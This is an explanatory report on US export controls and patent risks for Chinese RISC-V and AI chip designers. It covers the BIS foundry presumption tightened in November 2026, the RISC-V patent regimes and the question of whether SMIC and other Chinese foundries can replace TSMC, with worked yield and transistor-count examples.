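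Export restrictions can still apply to a circuit block after it is delivered. After dropping CSCC in 2020, Cadence agreed to transfer its IP to Phytium, which shared some of CSCC's staff and was not yet on the Entity List. BIS still treated the transfer as a violation, because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were illegal. A Chinese company that takes over another's licences therefore has to check how the other company got them.

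A move to SMIC raises a further problem because SMIC is on the Entity List. Even if the Shanghai company bought an American PHY legally, it may need a BIS licence to send SMIC a layout containing that PHY, since this would transfer American technology to a listed firm. A Chinese PHY would avoid this problem if its design contained no American technology.

BIS has less control over a PHY that Innosilicon or AkroStar develops in China and licenses to a Chinese customer. It could still restrict the vendor's access to American design software by putting the vendor on the Entity List, as it did with Empyrean in 2024. A listing could also make it harder for the vendor to have test chips made at TSMC, where Innosilicon says it has proved its most advanced blocks.

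## Can patents on processor internals stop a RISC-V chip?

Patents on processor internals can stop a RISC-V chip, but only in countries where someone holds a relevant patent and enforces it. As of December 2026, there appeared to be no widely reported patent suit over a RISC-V core. A Chinese company probably faces less risk selling a chip at home than abroad.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention in one country, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Engineers who come up with the same idea on their own can still infringe the patent.

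### What members of RISC-V International promise

A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what its owner can stop others from doing. RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026) deal with "necessary claims". These are claims that a designer can't avoid infringing when following a compulsory part of the specification, because there is no technically reasonable alternative.

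A member that contributes to the specification gives everyone with permission to use the specification a free licence to the patent claims needed to implement that contribution. Members also promise not to sue over their own contributions or over the original Berkeley manuals of 2011 to 2016. If a member sues and does not withdraw the suit within 30 days of a warning, it loses its own licences. A member may still countersue if someone else sues first.

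A company that leaves RISC-V International is still bound by these promises for whatever it contributed, and it may sell a relevant patent only to a buyer who accepts the same obligations in writing. This could matter to Chinese members, because the organisation can expel a company whose membership might break sanctions or export law. The expelled company would lose its member's licence, but it could presumably keep using the specification under the open licence available to everyone, with the other members still bound not to sue it.

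Members' patent promises do not fully cover even the instruction set itself. Each member's promises cover only its own contributions and the original manuals. If one member contributes a new matrix instruction, and a second member that took no part in the work holds a patent on it, the second member's promises do not cover that instruction. Companies outside the association have made no such promises.

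### Techniques inside the processor

The regulations also exclude "enabling technologies", which are technologies a product may need but the specification does not set out. These include most of what makes a processor fast.

Branch prediction is a good example. The RISC-V instruction `beq` ("branch if equal") compares two registers and jumps to another part of the program if they match. A fast processor predicts the result so that it can start on later instructions before the comparison finishes, and it discards that work if the prediction is wrong. The specification defines the comparison and the jump but leaves the prediction to the designer.

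Suppose one command in five is a branch, each wrong guess wastes 15 clock ticks, and the processor otherwise completes four commands per tick. With no wrong guesses, 1,000 commands would take 250 ticks. A predictor that is right 90% of the time makes 20 mistakes, which add 300 ticks, for a total of 550. One that is right 98% of the time makes four mistakes, for a total of 310. The better predictor makes the processor nearly 80% faster, so a designer can't just leave out prediction to avoid a patent.

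Fast processors also need caches, small memories that hold copies of recently used data, and out-of-order execution, which lets them do a later addition while an earlier fetch is still under way. The basic forms of both are free to use, because IBM built computers with them in the 1960s and any patents from that time have expired. The patent risk comes from newer refinements. In Electronics World's *Is RISC-V marching into a legal minefield?*, Arfan Ghani, a professor of computer engineering, mentions hybrid branch predictors, which combine several ways of guessing which instructions will run next, and names Intel, IBM, Qualcomm and Arm as companies that may hold patents on such refinements.

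US patent 8,549,339 covers a way for the cores of a multi-core processor to communicate. Its owner, Redstone Logics, sued Qualcomm in 2024 over processors that used Arm's architecture. In June 2026 it sued again, alleging that Qualcomm's newer Oryon design infringes the same patent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Qualcomm Hit With Second Redstone Patent Suit Over Core Design* (2026). Changing the core design therefore did not end the dispute. The cores of a 64-core RISC-V processor also have to communicate, and if they used the patented method, Redstone could bring the same claim against the chip's maker in the United States.

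### What comes with an open-source core

A company that uses an open-source core gets whatever patent licence comes with the code. RISC-V International lets its own software projects choose Apache 2.0, MIT or 2-clause BSD, and many hardware projects use these licences too. XiangShan, a fast open-source core from the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, uses a Chinese licence called Mulan PSL v2.

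| Licence | Do contributors license their patents? | Does a user who sues over the code lose that licence? | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No specific exclusion |
| Mulan PSL v2 | Yes | Yes, even if only an affiliate sues | Patent licence excludes modifications |
| MIT and 2-clause BSD | No mention of patents | No such term | No mention of patents |

The last column matters because chip companies rarely use a core without changing it. If a company rebuilds XiangShan's branch predictor, the contributors' patent licence does not cover the company's changes. Apache 2.0 covers slightly more, but only patents that a contribution infringed when its author submitted it. Some lawyers think the MIT and BSD licences imply a patent licence, but a company that relied on this might have to persuade a court.

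The larger limitation of all four licences is that they bind only people who contributed to the code. Redstone could sue over an open-source core just as it could over a secret one, unless it had contributed.

### Patents and export controls

Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. The EAR don't cover information in published patents and applications unless it is under a secrecy order, so BIS can't stop an engineer in Shanghai from reading a published patent on an American branch predictor.

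Export controls can therefore block access to a design, while a patent can only restrict the use of an invention that its owner has already disclosed. When Arm refused to sell Alibaba its Neoverse V cores, it withheld designs that Alibaba had never seen. Reading patents is still no substitute for buying a core, because a patent describes one technique and leaves out most of the engineering needed to build a working processor.

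A government also can't turn patent enforcement on and off the way BIS did with access to chip design software in 2025. Private companies own most of the patents and decide whether to sue, usually for financial reasons.

### Lawsuits and filings so far

In 2022 Apple sued the American start-up Rivos over alleged theft of confidential information and poaching of staff, according to Electropages' *Apple sues new RISC-V startup Rivos in alleged IP theft and poaching* (2022). This is the best-known intellectual-property case involving a RISC-V company, and it was not about patents. Electronics World cites the case as a warning to RISC-V developers, but Apple could have made the same complaint if Rivos had been designing Arm processors.

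The apparent lack of patent suits is only mildly reassuring, because patent owners often wait to sue until a product earns enough to justify a suit. The research firm SHD Group estimated that 1.9% of the systems-on-chip shipped in 2022 had a RISC-V processor.

Companies and universities have meanwhile filed many patents of their own. China's patent office published 1,061 patents involving RISC-V in 2023, up from 10 in 2018, according to a Reuters review in Firstpost's *China bets on open-source chips as US export controls mount* (2024). By then the total was 2,508 in China and 2,018 in the United States. Alibaba and Huawei were the fourth- and fifth-largest filers. The country figures count patents by where they were published, so they don't show how many belong to Chinese owners. Electronics World puts Chinese chip designers' share of RISC-V patents worldwide at about 40%, citing unnamed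 industry trackers.

Such counts also miss many of the patents that matter most. An older Arm patent on caches could cover a RISC-V processor without mentioning RISC-V. RIOS Lab, a RISC-V research group, has therefore analysed thousands of Arm and MIPS patents, looking at which will soon expire and which have led to lawsuits. Designers can use this kind of search to find patents they might infringe before paying for masks, but they can't be sure of finding them all.

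### The Chinese patent alliance

In August 2023, nine Chinese companies, among them VeriSilicon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, formed a RISC-V patent alliance in Shanghai. They promised not to sue one another and agreed to pool their patents. VeriSilicon's chairman, Dai Weimin, told the launch event that the alliance can provide patents from the pool to a member sued by an outsider, according to Yuan of the news site JW Insights. The alliance also plans to license patents to outsiders in its own name, according to a South China Morning Post report reproduced by Nenni in *China’s top chip designers form RISC-V patent alliance to promote semiconductor self-sufficiency*.

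The promise removes the risk that Chinese RISC-V companies will sue each other. The pool could also deter foreign chipmakers from suing. If Qualcomm sued a member, for instance, that member might find a patent in the pool that Qualcomm's phone chips infringe, and countersue. This threat would not deter a patent owner that sells no chips, since it has no products to countersue over. Dai said at the launch that the members still had to work out how the alliance would operate.

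### Protection for chip layouts

China revised its rules protecting chip layouts in 2026, for the first time since 2001. A layout right is separate from a patent and covers the arrangement of a chip's components and wires. Two companies can use the same method of branch prediction without infringing each other's layout rights if each draws its own circuit.

Applicants for circuit layout registration must now state which part of the layout is original, and anyone may ask the authorities to revoke a registration that breaks the rules, officials explained in 大河网's *修订后的《集成电路布图设计保护条例》公布* (2026). Courts base damages on the owner's loss or the infringer's gain, or on a multiple of the normal licence fee if neither is clear. They can add punitive damages in serious cases. The revised rules took effect on 15 October and also cover photonic and quantum circuits, according to China IP Law Update's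 *China’s Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026).

China's revised rules on chip layout designs will probably matter more to PHY vendors, whose finished layouts a dishonest customer could copy, than to core designers, who often sell code. The industry group USITO notes in *China Revises Regulations on the Protection of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026) that the new rules add no export controls or limits on foreign companies' access to the market. The rules do not protect a RISC-V designer from someone else's patent.

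### Selling the chip in China

A foreign company needs a Chinese patent to stop sales in China. An inventor who first applies in the United States generally has 12 months to apply in China. After that, the inventor's own published application usually rules out a Chinese patent on the same invention, so an owner who skipped China can't get one later when a Chinese rival appears. Large processor companies do apply in China, however, so these rules reduce the risk to Chinese chipmakers but don't remove it.

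If such a company sued the maker of the 64-core RISC-V processor, the maker could ask China's patent office to cancel the patent. If the patent survived and the court found infringement, the court would normally order the maker to stop infringing. But under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2016, judges can order the infringer to pay instead if a ban would harm the national or public interest. A company that supplies processors for government computers could make a strong case for paying instead.

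It is unclear how a Chinese court would treat a foreign patent owner. Loongson's dispute over MIPS rights gives little guidance, because both sides were Chinese. Several likely plaintiffs, including Qualcomm and Intel, earn substantial revenue in China and might not want to risk it. On balance, patents could make a RISC-V chip more expensive to sell in China but are unlikely to keep an important one off the market.

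### Selling it abroad

A chipmaker has to consider the patents of every country where its chip is made or sold. If TSMC manufactures the processor in Taiwan, the owner of a Taiwanese patent can sue there even if every finished chip goes to China.

American courts do not automatically ban a product that infringes a patent. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision, a patent owner seeking a ban has had to show, among other things, that money would not adequately compensate it, which is difficult for a company that sells no products. Damages can still be large. VLSI, which acquired its patents from other companies, has pursued Intel since 2017 in litigation worth about $3 billion. One of its patents covers ways of choosing which core should run a task, according to PC Gamer's *A $3 billion infringement suit against Intel has opened up once more*.

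A patent owner who wants to keep the chip out of the United States can file a complaint with the International Trade Commission (ITC), a US government agency, under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. The ITC can't award damages, but it can order customs officers to stop infringing imports without proof that money would be inadequate compensation. The owner must show that a US industry related to the patent exists, for example through research or licensing in the country. The president can overrule a ban on policy grounds within 60 days.

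The usual import ban covers only the companies named in the case. If the patent owner named only the Chinese processor company, an unrelated manufacturer could still import servers containing the chip. To stop those servers too, the owner would have to name the server maker or obtain a broader order against all infringing imports, which is harder to get.

Manufacturing patents can have the same result. In June 2026 the ITC was close to an initial ruling on TSMC chips made at 7 nanometres and below, in a case over five patents that came from the rival foundry UMC. Republican lawmakers were urging it to block the imports, according to *Republican lawmakers urge federal agency to block imports of infringing TSMC chips* (James, 2026). Such a ban could affect a Chinese company's chips because of how TSMC made them, whatever instruction set they used.

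An exporter that loses a patent case can pay for a licence, if the owner will grant one, or redesign the part that infringes. Engineers can often find another way for cores to communicate, but the company has to pay for new masks and test the chip again. If it can do neither, it may lose the American market while continuing to sell the same chip in China.

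## When may a foreign foundry make a Chinese-designed chip?

Since 19 November 2026, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea has generally needed a US licence to supply a Chinese designer with any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below. The requirement applies whatever instruction set the chip uses, and it covers phone processors and RISC-V server chips as well as AI accelerators. BIS presumes that all of them are controlled AI chips, and it no longer accepts the usual evidence to the contrary when the designer is Chinese. Foundries can still make many chips for Chinese designers on older processes, such as 28 nanometres.

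### How a US rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule covers AI chips made abroad with specified American technology or equipment. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), nobody can produce advanced chips without American technology, software and tools. So in practice, whether TSMC needs a licence depends on the chip and its destination.

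Under the rule, TSMC needs permission to deliver the chips but not to make or store them. However, few customers would pay for chips they might never receive.

The foundry is responsible for getting the classification right. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction and could also restrict its supply of American machines. TSMC and Samsung depend on those machines, so they have a strong reason to turn down a doubtful order.

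### What a foundry can check

A foundry knows which process it is using and how big the die is, but not necessarily how fast the finished product will be. In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a list of warning signs, including a product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that saw this sign had to investigate, and if it could not resolve the concern, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

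By January 2025, BIS had concluded that this warning sign was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were fast enough to fall under 3A090, but the warning sign did not cover them. A customer could also understate its chip's performance. Some contracts forbid the foundry to examine the customer's design files, and even with the files, a foundry may struggle to work out the chip's speed.

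Packaging made the problem worse. Suppose a customer orders dies with 40 billion transistors each, below the old warning level, and sends them to a separate packaging firm. If that firm joins two of them, the product has 80 billion transistors and perhaps twice the TPP, but the foundry has seen only the individual dies.

### Sophgo and the order of November 2024

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a die TSMC had made, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese company that also designs RISC-V processors, including the SG2042 server chip. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

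The Commerce Department first responded within weeks. Reuters reported in November 2024, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping some chips to Chinese customers from 11 November. These were chips for AI accelerators and graphics processors made at 7 nanometres or below. The letter appears to have been an "is-informed" letter, the kind BIS later used to cut off chip design software.

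The department did not publish the letter, so its exact terms are uncertain. A clause in the January 2025 rule protects customers whom BIS had exempted, during the previous year, from licence requirements imposed by such letters. The clause is consistent with the reported order but does not name TSMC.

Because the order covered only AI accelerators and graphics processors, TSMC still had to know which of its customers' chips were of those types. A customer willing to mislead TSMC about a chip's performance could also mislead it about the chip's type. BIS wrote in January that the risk of such deception "is not hypothetical", again without naming a company.

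### The foundry presumption

In January 2025 BIS switched to a presumption based on facts that a foundry can check for itself. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Foundries had to comply from 31 January.

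Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are normally exempt from 3A090 if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. A phone chip would easily qualify, but the foundry cannot rely on the exemption until it has overcome the presumption that the chip is designed or marketed for data centres.

The note to 3A090.a lists three ways to do so, labeled a, b and c. The law firm ArentFox Schiff also says there are three in its summary of the rule.

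**An approved or authorised designer (a).** BIS's list of approved designers had 33 names in January 2025. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but the list also has MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony from Japan and Infineon from Germany. The foundry can rely on an approved designer's figures for a chip's TPP and performance density. The chip is still subject to control, so a fast Nvidia accelerator falls under 3A090.a based on the figures Nvidia reports.

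To join the list, a company must give BIS details of its ownership and record-keeping. A committee of US agencies then considers its compliance history, its ability to prevent diversion and its relationships with other companies, and may want to inspect its premises. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo are not eligible. BIS reasons that they could come under "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries.

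An authorised designer is a company that has not been through this vetting but has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS treats as a close partner. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent may be located in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The company must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a form with questions about the customer, such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

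BIS meant this status to be temporary. Under the 2025 text, a designer that wants the status after 13 April 2026 must also apply to join the approved list, and the status ends 180 days after the application. A start-up that applied on 1 June would lose the status on 28 November unless BIS had approved its application by then.

**The foundry's own check (b).** A foundry that also packages the chip can count the transistors in the finished package. It must package the chip outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries and attest that the total is below 30 billion. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

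**An approved packager's count (c).** The same limits apply if a packaging firm on a second BIS list packages the chip and makes the attestation. This list had 24 names in January 2025, including ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, TSMC and Samsung. The Chinese packager JCET is not on it, so a Chinese designer that used JCET for its advanced chips would have had to switch packagers to use this exception.

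Nobody literally counts the transistors. BIS uses an estimate for each die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

Transistor density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, even if the design uses fewer. The firm making the attestation adds up the estimates for the dies in the package. It doesn't need to open the design file or trust the customer's description.

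If a 7-nanometre process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at about 333 mm². The Shanghai company's 500 mm² accelerator would count as having 45 billion transistors, so neither the foundry's check nor the packager's count could have cleared it. On a 12-nanometre process that fits 30 million per square millimetre, a die would reach the limit at 1,000 mm², which is larger than a standard lithography machine can print. Any package with a single 12-nanometre die would therefore pass.

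A chip that passes the transistor count is no longer presumed to be a 3A090 chip, but it may still be one. If a chip with 25 billion transistors has the TPP and performance density of a 3A090 chip, the foundry still needs a licence for it. BIS considers this very unlikely when a trusted packager has confirmed the count.

### Which exceptions closed in November 2026

In its summary, BIS says the new rule reduces "the number of pathways" for overcoming the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips. BIS says this gives the US government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster says the affected exceptions depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

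The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported on 17 November that BIS had withdrawn both the foundry's own check and the approved packager's count for designers located in China or with an ultimate parent there. Only the exception for approved and authorised designers remains, and Chinese-owned companies cannot get either status.

| Exception | Could a Chinese-owned designer use it before 19 November 2026? | Can it now? |
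|---|---|---|
| a. Approved or authorised designer | No | No |
| b. Foundry packages the chip and attests to the count | Yes | No |
| c. Approved packager attests to the count | Yes | No |

No exception to the presumption therefore remains for such a company, so the foundry has to apply for a licence even if everyone involved agrees that the chip is far too slow to fall under 3A090.

The same two exceptions are also no longer available to designers from Russia and other countries of concern, or to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to ETNews, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia, dividing an AI design into chips below the transistor limit, and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company now loses the exceptions because of both its location and its parent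 company, but an independent Singapore company can still apply for the approved list.

BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, but which BIS never enforced. The foundry presumption came from a separate rule published a day after the Diffusion Rule, and BIS tightened that presumption when it cancelled the Diffusion Rule.

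### A 12-nanometre RISC-V chip, before and after

Suppose the company behind the 64-core RISC-V server processor is private, based in Shenzhen and not on the Entity List. TSMC makes the chip on a 12-nanometre process, and ASE packages it in Taiwan. At 30 million transistors per square millimetre, its 167 mm² die counts as having about 5 billion transistors.

TSMC is ready to deliver a batch on 18 November 2026. Because the process is below 16/14 nanometres, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a. The Shenzhen company is neither approved nor authorised, but ASE is an approved packager. ASE's attestation that the package has about 5 billion transistors, a sixth of the limit, overcomes the presumption.

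TSMC can now classify the chip by its real TPP, about 82. That puts it in the lightly controlled category 3A991, so TSMC can send it to Shenzhen for civilian use without a licence.

The next batch is ready on 20 November. The design has not changed, and ASE could sign the same attestation, but BIS no longer accepts it for this designer. The presumption therefore still applies, and TSMC has to treat a processor with a TPP of 82 as a data-centre AI chip and get a licence before delivering it.

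The company can ask TSMC to apply for a licence, though the result is hard to predict. BIS normally reviews shipments of 3A090 chips from Taiwan to China with a presumption of denial, but this chip falls under 3A090 only by presumption. An application that states the chip's real TPP ought to have a better chance than one for an AI accelerator.

The company could also redesign the chip for 28 nanometres, where foundries use flat transistors and the presumption does not apply. If that process fits half as many transistors into each square millimetre, the same design needs about 333 mm². The chip will probably be slower and use more power. The company will also have to replace its PHYs and pay for new masks. It could instead move production to SMIC in China.

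A subsidiary in Taiwan would not help, since its parent would still be in Shenzhen. If an approved American company designed a nearly identical processor, TSMC could rely on that company's own figures and make the chip as before. TSMC can no longer accept the Shenzhen company's own figures as proof of what its chip is.

### Which AI chips the change affects

The new rule changes little for the Shanghai company's accelerator, which falls under 3A090.a on its own figures and already needed a licence.

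It makes a bigger difference to weaker AI chips. For example, a 7-nanometre accelerator of 300 mm² with a TPP of 1,500 counts as 27 billion transistors, so it is under the limit, and its TPP is just below the lowest threshold in 3A090. Under the published rules, TSMC could have supplied it without a licence until 18 November. Without anyone breaking the published limits, a customer could put two of them in a server and have nearly as much computing power as one of the Shanghai company's accelerators. The two would be less convenient because they have to exchange data over slower links.

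Chinese companies seem to have been using advanced foreign processes for AI chips. A source with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that some still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters could not verify under what arrangements TSMC had made those chips, so it is unclear how they fit with the reported 2024 order, which was supposed to have stopped TSMC from supplying such chips. BIS may have exempted some of them, or the customers may have described them as something other than AI chips.

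Because BIS has closed off use of the transistor count, it no longer has to worry that a Chinese designer will divide a large accelerator into small packages, but foundries also can no longer supply thousands of ordinary chips without a licence. The burden on ordinary customers will be modest if officials process licence applications quickly. Otherwise, the rule will work much like a ban on advanced foreign manufacturing for Chinese designers.

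### What TSMC and Samsung have done

TSMC has said little in public, and the more detailed accounts come from unnamed people. On 20 November, TSMC told Reuters that it knew of the new rules and would comply with them "as applicable", and that it did not comment on market rumours.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC was halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. The same people had seen TSMC guidance that generally allows affected Chinese designers to use its older 28 and 40 nanometre processes, provided that their chips do not use HBM or need advanced packaging, according to The Straits Times.

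This guidance seems stricter than the foundry presumption, which doesn't cover an ordinary 28-nanometre chip. TSMC may be applying other restrictions, since HBM is itself a controlled item. It may also want to avoid having another of its dies end up in a product it knew nothing about.

TSMC is reportedly checking more closely where its customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, and who packages and ships the chips. The checks also cover orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including ones in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. TSMC may therefore question a Taiwanese design company that has a large Chinese shareholder, even if the company's ultimate parent is Taiwanese.

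*美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Samsung and TSMC had both told Chinese customers they would stop some shipments until the US government granted licences. The newspaper identified two of Samsung's Chinese customers as Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It did not report that Samsung had stopped every chip for either company, and the number of chips held back is unknown.

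Some customers outside China may be waiting too. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed whether they complied. This is plausible, because TSMC must find out who owns a designer before it can tell which exceptions are available. Such a pause could end within days for a company with simple ownership.

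No mainland Chinese company was among the 33 original names on the approved list, and Reuters reported in November 2026 that there were still none. This is unsurprising given BIS's eligibility rule, and a Chinese company can't get onto the list by improving its compliance record.

### Phone, television and car chips

A modern phone processor is a logic chip made well below 16 nanometres, so the presumption covers it. Suppose a Chinese phone maker designs its own processor with 20 billion transistors and an AI unit that does 45 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The chip has a TPP of 360, less than a quarter of the lowest limit in 3A090, and is plainly not for data centres.

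Until November, the foundry could have treated the chip as a phone chip if an approved packager confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The *Financial Times* reported that the new rule restricts this way of showing that a chip is not for AI. 박 writes that an industry source told the newspaper the US government would probably license chips for consumer phones, but waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. Phone makers plan their launches around a delivery date, so a licence that arrives three months late may be of little use.

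The rule's effect depends on who designed the chip. Chinese phone makers can keep buying processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, because both are approved designers, but a phone maker that designs its own loses access to TSMC until a licence is granted. The rule may therefore push some Chinese phone makers back to American and Taiwanese suppliers, at least for a while.

Televisions and cars also use advanced logic chips, many of them made on 16- and 14-nanometre processes. Morales (2026) points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that these processes are about a decade old, so the presumption reaches well beyond the leading AI chips, most of which use 7 nanometres or below. BIS presumably drew the line at 16/14 nanometres because foundries generally switched to non-planar transistors at that point, and a powerful accelerator is much harder to build without them.

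### China's response

China objected the day after BIS announced the rule. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the United States had departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way". The ministry also said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation.

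Both statements respond to the whole rule, including its limits on data centres and on shipments to South-East Asia, and neither says what China would do about foundries. China appears to have announced no specific countermeasure by early December.

China can bargain over US export rules, since its control over rare-earth exports helped to end the 2025 restrictions on chip design software. BIS imposed those restrictions through private letters, which are easier to cancel than a published regulation like the foundry rule. But BIS has set aside published rules too, including the one on affiliates of listed companies. A Chinese designer deciding whether to move a chip from TSMC to another foundry has to consider that the November 2026 restrictions might be gone before the new version is ready.

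## Can Chinese foundries take the place of foreign ones?

Chinese foundries can already replace foreign ones for most microcontrollers and other chips made at 28 nanometres and above. They can also make 7-nanometre chips, but in smaller numbers than TSMC and at a higher cost, especially when the die is large. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in short supply because no Chinese company yet makes it in volume.

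### What each factory can make

SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4% of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Most of SMIC's revenue comes from older processes. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia will use for its next AI processors, fits about 224 million, according to the research group Epoch AI. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor found N+3 denser than SMIC's earlier processes but still well behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency.

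Some accounts call SMIC's newest process 7-nanometre and others call it 5-nanometre. Node names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, so claims about SMIC's "5-nanometre" and "7-nanometre" output may refer to the same process.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, long used only older processes. It can now reportedly make 7-nanometre-class chips and expects to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

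Huawei also has links to several newer factories in southern China. One, PengXinWei, runs pilot production lines for Huawei, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, wants to make chips more advanced than 10 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that Huawei's factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. In February 2026, TrendForce still described them as preparing to start.

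Estimates of China's total advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more. Patel and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, made what they called a conservative forecast that SMIC alone could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce cites sources of the newspaper Nikkei who put the whole country's output at under 20,000 in early 2026, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output, since a factory can have machines installed long before it runs them all at full speed. The two sources may also define "advanced" differently.

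### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

To print a layer of a chip, a foundry projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. TSMC makes its most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. So SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres, with water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

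A DUV machine of this kind, called an immersion scanner, can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. A 7-nanometre chip has some lines only about 40 nanometres apart. The foundry can print these by splitting the pattern between two masks. It prints every other line with the first mask, then the lines in between with the second.

The foundry must print the second set of lines in exactly the right place. If the lines and gaps are each meant to be 20 nanometres wide and the second mask is 5 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 15 and 25 nanometres, and lines may touch across the narrower ones. Foundries can avoid some of this risk by coating the sides of each printed line and then dissolving the line, which leaves two thinner ones. Repeating the process produces four. This method needs fewer precise exposures for the lines but requires additional masks to cut them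 to length.

These methods, called multi-patterning, raise costs because each extra exposure takes time on an expensive scanner and requires more coating, etching and inspection. If a layer takes three exposures instead of one, a scanner gets through a third as many layers a day. The extra steps also reduce yield, the share of chips that work. If there are 30 extra steps and each ruins 1% of the chips, only 74% survive.

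SMIC could probably go beyond the 5-nanometre class with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, but Epoch AI expects the growing complexity to keep it at 5 to 7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. Epoch AI also expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only 20% denser.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the public estimates are unreliable. A 2025 Korean press story, reposted by a SemiWiki user, put SMIC's 5-nanometre yield at about 30% and its price 50% above TSMC's. Wccftech relayed a rumour of 60–70% but advised readers not to trust it. Both yield figures are also hard to interpret without the die size.

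### From wafers to good chips

A speck of dust that ruins a large chip wastes much more silicon than one that ruins a small chip. Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has a 137 mm² die. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work on the same process.

The same method gives an estimate for the Shanghai company's 500 mm² accelerator, assuming that the die stays the same size when the company moves it to SMIC. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 111 complete dies of that size. Each covers 3.65 times the area of the phone chip, so its chance of having no defect is 0.7 multiplied by itself 3.65 times:

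yield = 0.7^3.65 ≈ 27%

good dies per wafer = 111 × 0.27 ≈ 30

A thousand wafers a month would therefore provide about 30,000 accelerators before any losses in packaging. If only 30% of the phone chips worked, the accelerator's yield would fall to about 1%:

| Die | Dies per wafer | Good dies if 70% of phone chips work | Good dies if 30% of phone chips work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 459 | 321 | 138 |
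| 64-core server processor, 167 mm² | 371 | 240 | 86 |
| Accelerator, 500 mm² | 111 | 30 | 1.4 |
| Largest printable die, about 800 mm² | 64 | 8 | 0.06 |

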